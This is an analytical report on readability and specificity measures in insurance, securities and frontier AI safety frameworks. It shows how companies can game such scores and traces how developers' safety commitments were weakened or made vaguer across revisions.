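Florida Statutes' *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023) requires a score of 45 and specifies how to calculate it. A semicolon or colon counts as the end of a sentence, so a 30-word sentence with two semicolons counts as three sentences averaging ten words. An insurer that punctuated a whole policy of 30-word sentences this way would raise its score by about 20 points (20 × 1.015) without making the policy easier to understand.

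The insurer can also leave medical terms, legally required wording and any word the policy defines out of the calculation. So it can exclude a difficult word by defining it, however difficult the definition is. West Virginia Code's *Minimum policy language simplification standards* has similar rules, and also says the insurer may use the pronunciation with fewer syllables when a dictionary gives two equally acceptable ones.

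In both states an officer of the insurer certifies the score, and the regulator may ask for more information. Neither law requires the insurer to show that customers understand the policy, and evidence that the laws improved understanding is hard to find. Insurance Journal's *I'm not convinced the readability laws work* (2019) criticizes such laws for not addressing what policies say. Florida's law also directs insurers to avoid "unnecessarily long, complicated, or obscure words", but it sets no numerical limit on them.

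From October 1998, the SEC (1998) required companies to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in plain English. Regulators began by asking for short sentences, active verbs and little jargon rather than setting a readability formula. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, found that the rule substantially changed how managers wrote. Even in 10-Ks, which the rule did not cover, companies became more likely to improve their style before selling new shares.

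The improvement in prospectuses did not last. *Regulating Substance Through Form* (McClane, 2018) scored 2,255 IPO prospectuses on the features in the SEC's rule and handbook. Scores rose steeply after January 1998, peaked in mid-2000 and then drifted down. Scores for the section where managers discuss results ended up well below their earlier level. Copying from other companies' prospectuses fell after the rule took effect but began to rise again in 2003.

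That year, the SEC warned companies against boilerplate in the managers' discussion. McClane found that copying in that section then increased, if anything, more than in other sections. One explanation he offers is that closer scrutiny made lawyers more cautious, so they used wording they thought was safe.

Christopher Cox (2007), then the SEC's chairman, said in *Closing Remarks to the Second Annual Corporate Governance Summit* that the agency might soon use the Fog and Flesch-Kincaid formulas to judge whether companies were complying. A consulting firm had scored 40 companies' explanations of executive pay. Their average Flesch score was 34.86, below the minimum that most states with readability standards set for insurance forms. Their average Fog score was 16.45, but the software capped scores at 17, a limit that 15 of the 40 companies had reached or passed.

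Cox admitted that the formulas were only a rough guide and could not measure a disclosure's accuracy or completeness. He also repeated the firm's view that a copy editor could have fixed many of the problems in a few hours. A company could therefore have passed such a test with little work, even if it explained its pay policy no better than before.

Posner's *Cox says lawyers are at it again* reports that Cox promised the SEC would enforce plain English more and more strictly. By 2016 the subject had become a lower priority. That year the SEC published 341 pages of ideas for reforming company disclosures, which included two sentences on plain English, according to IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016).

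Evidence is mixed on whether investors gained. Bonsall and Miller's study of the bond market suggests professional readers did. IR Magazine describes an experiment in which people who read a less readable earnings release relied more on outside analysts' comments. But McClane found no significant relationship between a prospectus's plain-English score and the offering's underpricing. He did find that more boilerplate was associated with more underpricing, but cautions that weaker companies may simply use more boilerplate.

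### Drafting with a language model

Language models make it much easier to write to a score, because a company can generate many drafts and keep the one that scores best. There is still little direct evidence that companies do this. Jaworski and Sutton cite Chiu (2025), who raises the concern that companies may use generative AI to write the narrative parts of their reports, making the text a less reliable guide to what managers think. Even before ChatGPT, Cao and colleagues noted anecdotal reports of investor-relations departments running drafts through algorithms to find the most effective wording.

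A company could easily do the same with a newer grader, such as the one in Jaworski and Sutton's study. They named the model that graded the annual reports and published their full prompts, which lets other researchers repeat the work but also lets any company grade a draft before publishing it. An AI developer aiming for the top grade could name a system and a target by writing, "Where appropriate, we may run our Northgate evaluation suite, which looks for signs of deception, against a target of 95%." This invented sentence would probably score well even though it commits the developer to nothing.

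The rewriting experiment by D'Antonio and colleagues suggests that a company choosing drafts by their specificity scores could often get a better score without any real change in how specific the text is.

### The cheapest way to improve each score

California's law and the EU's Code don't use a text score, so AI developers have little reason yet to write to one. The table shows what an author could do if that changed.

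| Measure | Cheapest way to improve the score | What happens to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the last version, to look unchanged | Change "will" to "may" and leave the rest alone | Weaker |
| Stickiness, to look freshly written | Replace every eighth word with a synonym | Nothing |
| Boilerplate | Change one word in each shared phrase | Nothing |
| Specificity | Add names and dates to the background | Nothing |
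| Weak modals | Replace "may" with "can" or "reserve the right to" | Nothing |
| Fog and Flesch | Split sentences, or delete conditions | Nothing, or vaguer |
| Bog | Replace passive verbs with active ones | Sometimes clearer |
| File size | Compress the images | Nothing |
| Bloat | Delete explanations and examples | Nothing, or vaguer |
| Language-model rating | Redraft until the model's score rises | Unpredictable |
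| Number of strong commitments | Split one promise into three | Nothing |
| Grading sheet | Give a trivial act a named body and a deadline | Clear, but asks for little |
| Hypothetical cases | Settle the known cases in the text | Clear only for those cases |

Some of these changes take minutes. A 5,000-word framework with 140 names, numbers and dates has a specificity score of 28.0. Thanking 40 outside reviewers by name would add 80 words and raise the score to 35.4.

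Boilerplate scores are just as easy to lower. In the earlier example of four very short frameworks, three developers begin a sentence with "We will evaluate each". If Developer A changed "evaluate" to "assess", its score under the American rule would fall from 27% to zero. The other two developers' scores would also fall to zero, because only half the group would still use the phrase.

Readability formulas and the bloat measure are easy to fool. Worse, they can reward an author for removing useful detail. For example, the invented promise says the developer will test a model again "whenever the computing power used to train it has quadrupled". Deleting that condition would roughly halve the promise's Fog score, but the developer would no longer have said when it would test.

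The grading sheet makes it harder to score well with vague writing, but an author can still score well with an empty promise. The commitment "Within 30 days of each release, our Safety Council will discuss whether to take further action" gets full marks on all six components. The marks are fair, since anyone with the council's minutes could check whether it held the discussion. But a five-minute conversation would keep the promise, so the grader also needs to record how much a commitment requires the company to do.

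### How well the defences work

Scores for old versions are the least open to gaming, because developers could not write to a measure that nobody had yet applied to them. Once researchers publish their grading criteria, as Stelling and colleagues did, any developer can consult them before its next revision.

**Scoring only commitments** stops developers from raising their score by padding the background. The 40 reviewers' names would add nothing unless the developer listed them after a commitment such as "We will continue to consult the following experts." A person would then have to decide which names matter for judging whether the developer keeps its promise. This defence also depends on matching each commitment with its earlier version, so that splitting one promise into three doesn't count as making two new ones.

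Combining measures helps when a change that improves one score worsens another. Deleting the testing trigger improves the Fog score but lowers the grade for the trigger, so a researcher who checks both will notice. Setting a separate minimum for each measure is better than averaging them. New York does something similar for insurance policies. Its law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a Flesch score of at least 45, but a policy must also be "clear and coherent" and have the superintendent's approval.

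**Changing the test cases** makes the direct test of whether readers agree harder to game. In the earlier example, readers judged whether gaps of 3, 5, 8 and 14 months kept a promise to repeat safety tests "regularly". A developer that knew those cases could add, "Eight months is soon enough, and fourteen is too late." Disagreement on the four cases would fall from 28% to zero, but readers would still disagree about a gap of eleven months.

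If the cases are secret, outsiders might suspect the researcher of choosing them to suit a conclusion. To address this, the researcher can publish a hash of the file containing the cases before the developer releases its new version, then publish the cases after scoring. Anyone can then check that the file hasn't changed. Scoring the next revision will require new cases, since the old ones will be public.

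**A human audit of a random sample** works best on large collections, where nobody can read everything and authors can't predict which passages an auditor will choose. It is less effective on a single framework. If a developer has worded five of its 33 commitments to sound better than they are, an auditor who reads ten at random has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. If the developer has loosened only one important commitment, the chance of seeing it is 30%. With so few commitments, the auditor should read all 33.

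## What the measures show on frontier AI safety frameworks

Zhu traced each commitment through twelve framework revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This is the most direct evidence so far on how the frameworks change, but it concerns weakening rather than vagueness.

### How many commitments became weaker

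The table breaks down Zhu's results by developer and by whether the revision came before or after California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It counts removals and relocations as weakenings, as Zhu does.

| Developer | Weakenings before 2026 | Weakenings in 2026 | All weakenings | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 of 32 (94%) | – | 30 of 32 (94%) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 47 of 57 (82%) | 56 of 60 (93%) | 103 of 117 (88%) | 48 |
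| Naver | – | 11 of 15 (73%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 |
| Microsoft | – | 9 of 13 (69%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 8 |
| xAI | 19 of 32 (59%) | 24 of 34 (71%) | 43 of 66 (65%) | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 of 23 (74%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 23 of 39 (59%) | 19 |
| Meta | – | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 57 |
| All | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) | 230 of 306 (75%) | 173 |

Three revisions were exceptions to the pattern. Meta's 2026 framework and version 3.1 of Google's framework each strengthened more commitments than they weakened. xAI's December 2025 version changed only four existing commitments and weakened one.

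No single developer accounts for the overall result. The share of weakenings is 67% without Anthropic and between 73% and 78% when any other developer is left out. The overall share may be a few percentage points too high. On a sample of 50 commitments, it was 77% and 78% according to two other language models and 85% according to Zhu's own codes.

The 75% also covers only the commitments that changed. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, counting a commitment again each time its developer revised the framework. Developers weakened 43% of these, strengthened 14% and left 43% materially unchanged.

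They also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 framework. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings fall to 48% of all material changes. But this simple count gives a new promise to publish a summary the same weight as a looser promise about when to withhold a dangerous model, and the first doesn't make up for the second.

### Nine changes that separate weakness from vagueness

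Zhu recorded which dimension each change affected, such as scope, actor or threshold, but the paper gives totals by subject, not by dimension. About one in seven material changes concerned triggers and thresholds, where Zhu found that commitments repeatedly lost a figure or other quantitative anchor. This share doesn't measure how many commitments became vaguer, because some of these changes only moved or added a threshold, and commitments on other subjects can become vaguer too.

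The published totals therefore cannot show what share of the changes made a commitment vaguer. Zhu and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also quote individual changes, which are more informative. The table lists nine of them, beginning with the three test pairs.

| Change | Earlier version | Later version | Vaguer? | Weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold pair (Google) | An example figure and a fixed baseline | Neither | Yes | Yes, in the full sentence |
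| Safety-case pair (Google) | "Will" update | "May" update | Hardly | Yes |
| Pause pair (Anthropic) | Pause or delay | "Act promptly" | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewing body (Google) | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Yes | Unclear |
| Monitoring after release (Google) | Four listed sources of evidence | "post-market monitoring" | Yes | Yes |
| Honesty limit (xAI) | Dishonesty below 50% on the MASK test | Each risk must be "acceptable" | Yes | Unclear |
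| High-risk models (Meta) | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Yes | Yes |
| Framework review (Microsoft) | Every six months | At least every twelve months | No | Yes |
| Training pause (Anthropic, 2026) | Pause until a security standard is in place | Delay "as needed" while well ahead of competitors | Yes | Yes |

Zhu codes all nine changes as weakenings, and seven of them also made the wording vaguer. Microsoft's change is only a weakening. xAI's change made its wording vaguer but not clearly weaker, because the company might apply a stricter or a looser standard than 50%, and outsiders cannot tell which.

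Some of the earlier wording was also flawed. Google listed its three councils with "and/or" between them, so readers could not tell how many had to review a decision. Meta's change also partly strengthened its framework, because the new version requires the company to validate its safeguards before deployment, and Zhu flags the change as mixed.

The seven-out-of-nine result doesn't generalize to other frameworks, because the researchers quoted these changes as clear illustrations. But the nine changes can show which measures detect a loosened commitment. In the next table, "right" means the score got worse, "wrong" means it improved and "none" means it didn't change. The hand count covers both details and hedges. For Meta, the scores use the main clause of the promise ("we will not release" and "we will not deploy … unless").

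| Change | Specificity | Weak modals | Fog | Hand count | Grading sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold pair | Right | None | Right | Right | Right |
| Safety-case pair | None | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Pause pair | None | None | Right | None | Right |
| Reviewing body | Right | None | Depends | Right | Right |
| Monitoring after release | None | None | Depends | Right | Right |
| Honesty limit | Wrong | None | Right | Right | Right |
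| High-risk models | None | None | Right | Right | Right |
| Framework review | None | None | Right | None | None |
| Training pause, 2026 | None | None | Wrong | Right | Right |

The specificity score misses most of the changes, and it rises for xAI's even though the company removed a numerical limit. The score doesn't count "1 out of 2", but it counts the company's name, which begins the new sentence, as an organisation.

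Weak modals register only the change from "will" to "may". They miss all seven of the changes that made a commitment vaguer.

Fog seems to do much better, with six right answers, but the table includes only changes that loosened a commitment, and Fog also rises when a developer adds a useful condition, such as a trigger for repeating a test. Its one clear mistake is large, with Anthropic's promise to pause training scoring about 21 and the vaguer replacement, which has shorter words, scoring about 15. For two of Google's changes, the new wording is shorter but has a higher proportion of long words, so whether Fog rises or falls depends on the rest of the sentence.

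The hand count misses the pause pair and Microsoft's longer interval. The grading sheet misses only the interval, which the grader would record in a note. However, this comparison favors the sheet, because the earlier discussion of several of these changes shaped its rules. The sheet still needs to be tested on commitments that weren't used to write it.

The table leaves out similarity scores, which would show that all nine passages changed but not in which direction, and boilerplate scores, which depend on what other developers have written.

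### What developers' own accounts leave out

Changelogs might spare readers this scoring. Zhu compared 392 material changes, including new commitments, with the changelogs and announcements that accompanied eight of the revisions. xAI published no account of its other four revisions.

Under a strict test, an account identifies a change only if it tells readers that the commitment, or a specific group of commitments that includes it, changed and in which direction. The accounts failed this test for 64% of the changes. Under a lenient test, an account only has to point to the commitment or its group, and the accounts failed to do so for 30% of the changes.

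Google only partly disclosed the change to its threshold. It announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, which points readers to the right definitions, but it didn't say that it had removed the figure and baseline from one of them.

On the strict reading, the share of changes that the accounts did not identify ranged from 48% for version 3.1 of Google's framework to 86% for Microsoft's revision. Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words to accompany version 3.0 of its policy but left 58 of the 86 changes unidentified on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to identify a larger share of the changes, although eight revisions are too few to be sure of this.

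Zhu also found that developers' accounts left 70% of weakenings unidentified, but only 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears (33% and 30%). Developers pointed to both kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to state the direction of a change when it was a weakening. This could suggest that they play down bad news, but coders agreed less about these codes than about the changes themselves, and Zhu draws no conclusion about the developers' motives.

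A redline, which marks every edit in the document, identifies changes much better than a written summary. When Anthropic published version 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while its two written summaries left two unidentified. The redline didn't show whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened the policy. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the move to version 3.0, the largest revision that Zhu traced.

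### Why a score for one version cannot show a trend

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, mainly covers one version of each. Stelling and colleagues drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) and calculated a weighted average.

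Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54% according to the abstract, but 51% according to the results table.

The researchers conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what companies will do or to tell whether they have done what they promised. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for danger. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

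These results show that the frameworks were vague, but the overall score measures more than vagueness. A developer also loses points for having no executive risk officer or internal audit, and for writing "may" instead of "will", so a framework that precisely described very limited duties would score badly.

A score for only one version of a framework cannot show a trend, even if it measures only vagueness. Google scored 75% for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, the highest of any developer. The researchers based this score partly on the later sentence in the safety-case pair, which includes "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also found that Google's score on this criterion had fallen since version 2.0, but someone who saw only the 75% would think this was a strength.

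Google and xAI revised their frameworks during the project, which made that comparison possible. Google also lost points for its threshold definitions and for no longer naming its councils. xAI lost points for making outside testers' involvement discretionary, among other changes.

Scores also go out of date when companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic (100%) and Naver (90%) had the highest scores the researchers mention for how often developers evaluate their models. Anthropic scored well because version 2.2 of its framework set compute and time triggers for assessments, and Naver because it aimed to evaluate systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. According to Zhu, both companies removed these triggers in 2026.

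The overall scores are also not directly comparable with those in the first edition of the assessment, from 2024. That edition considered a wider set of documents, including research papers and the reports that developers publish with new models, so a lower score in the later edition could reflect the narrower set.

### Whether legal duties loosened the wording

SB 53's penalties give large developers a reason to word their frameworks loosely. But weakenings fell from 78% of material changes to existing commitments in revisions from before the law took effect to 72% in those since, which might suggest that the law slightly discouraged weakening.

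The difference comes from which developers revised their frameworks in each period. OpenAI (94%) appears only in the first period, and Meta (46%) only in the second. For the three developers in both periods, the combined share rose from 74% to 78%. It went up at Anthropic and xAI and down at Google.

The share of changes that developers failed to identify in their accounts rose after the law, from 60% to 67% on the strict reading and from 23% to 35% on the lenient one. Zhu notes that three revisions before the law and five after it are too few to show whether the law caused the rise.

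Microsoft itself cited regulation for one change, writing in its changelog that it adjusted its update schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, so the legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. This is evidence that regulation can weaken a commitment, but the new wording is no vaguer than the old.

To attribute vaguer wording to the law, a researcher would need to know how the wording would have changed without it. Researchers usually compare developers that the law covers with similar developers that it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. Suppose the share of commitments that become vaguer in a typical revision rises from 10% to 25% at covered developers and from 10% to 20% at the others. The law could then account for five percentage points of the 15-point rise at covered developers, provided nothing else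 affected the two groups differently.

This comparison isn't possible yet because too few developers have revised their frameworks more than once. The EU's rules may also apply to some of the twelve, even if California's law doesn't.

A comparison within one company is more practical. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. If legal risk leads to vaguer wording, the same promise should be vaguer in the compliance framework. The commitment on security audits fits this, because the compliance framework leaves out the sampling-based audit that the voluntary policy had mentioned. This is only one example, and a proper study would compare every promise that appears in both documents at the same date.

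The researcher would also have to allow for developers that revised their frameworks before the law took effect. California passed the law in 2025, and xAI published a new version of its framework two days before the law took effect. Zhu's split counts that version as "before", although xAI may have written it with the law in mind. The EU's Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, so the two sets of rules overlap in time. A study should treat the second half of 2025 as a separate period.

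### Developers' reasons for looser wording

Developers have reasons for flexible wording other than avoiding blame, since they are writing rules for models that don't exist yet. METR notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks and improve their tests. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that for some capabilities "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present".

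Competition is another reason. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in version 3.0, it said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment" and that the whole industry needed to address some risks together. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards.

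A developer may also decide that its original number measured the wrong thing. Naver said it had replaced a single performance-based criterion with separate ones for context, use case and impact. A model's performance alone may well be a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording can be appropriate if a framework is mainly meant to help a company learn to manage new risks. It is less suitable if regulators and the public are supposed to use the framework to hold the company to account, a role lawmakers have increasingly given it.

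These reasons justify changing commitments more than they justify making them vague. If Google decided that twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress was a poor example, it could have given a better figure and explained the choice. Naver could have added its new criteria and kept its quarterly goal. Competition can justify a weaker promise, but a developer can still say exactly when the weaker promise applies. OpenAI's framework comes fairly close to this by allowing changes to safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards.

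A developer can also set a definite target while being open about its uncertainty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an internal method for finding ways round the company's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, explained how it would judge the result and said it had only "moderate confidence" of success. It reported reaching the goal in October. Anthropic moves goals to the updates page when it completes or substantially changes them, so readers can compare the old wording with the new.

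### A protocol for tracking vagueness

The results for the nine changes suggest how to carry out a study that measures vagueness itself:

1. Match each commitment, along with any definitions it depends on, to its successor. Use edit distance only to find the passages that changed, then read all of them.
2. Have two coders, who don't know which version is newer, say whether each changed commitment became vaguer, clearer or neither. They should answer separately whether it became weaker or stronger, and "unclear" should be an option for both questions.
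3. Have the coders use the grading sheet to record which part changed. For xAI's honesty limit, they would enter "vaguer, because the trigger lost its figure" and "unclear whether weaker".
4. Include unchanged commitments and some that became firmer or more precise. All nine changes in the table went in one direction, so a measure that always reported a loosening would have seemed perfect.
5. Test the coders' answers with hypothetical cases. Readers should judge every commitment that the coders marked as vaguer or clearer, plus a random sample of the rest.
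6. Report the results as shares of all the commitments in the earlier version, and list new commitments separately.

The denominator used in the last step greatly affects the result. Suppose a framework has 40 commitments. In the next version, six become vaguer, two become clearer, seven change only in strength, three disappear and 22 stay the same. The developer has made 15% of its commitments vaguer and 5% clearer. Of the 18 commitments that changed, however, 33% became vaguer.

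One such result is not enough to show a trend, and the researcher should write down what would count as a trend before coding. A reasonable rule is that more commitments become vaguer than clearer in most of a developer's revisions, and also between the first version and the latest.

Comparing versions directly matters because small edits can add up. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy, the fourth revision since version 3.0. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A study should trace each threshold from the version where it first appeared.

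Researchers could also compare versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A comparison with the 2025 version should start with that threshold and what OpenAI promises to do when a model crosses it, because looser wording there could affect a decision about an actual model.
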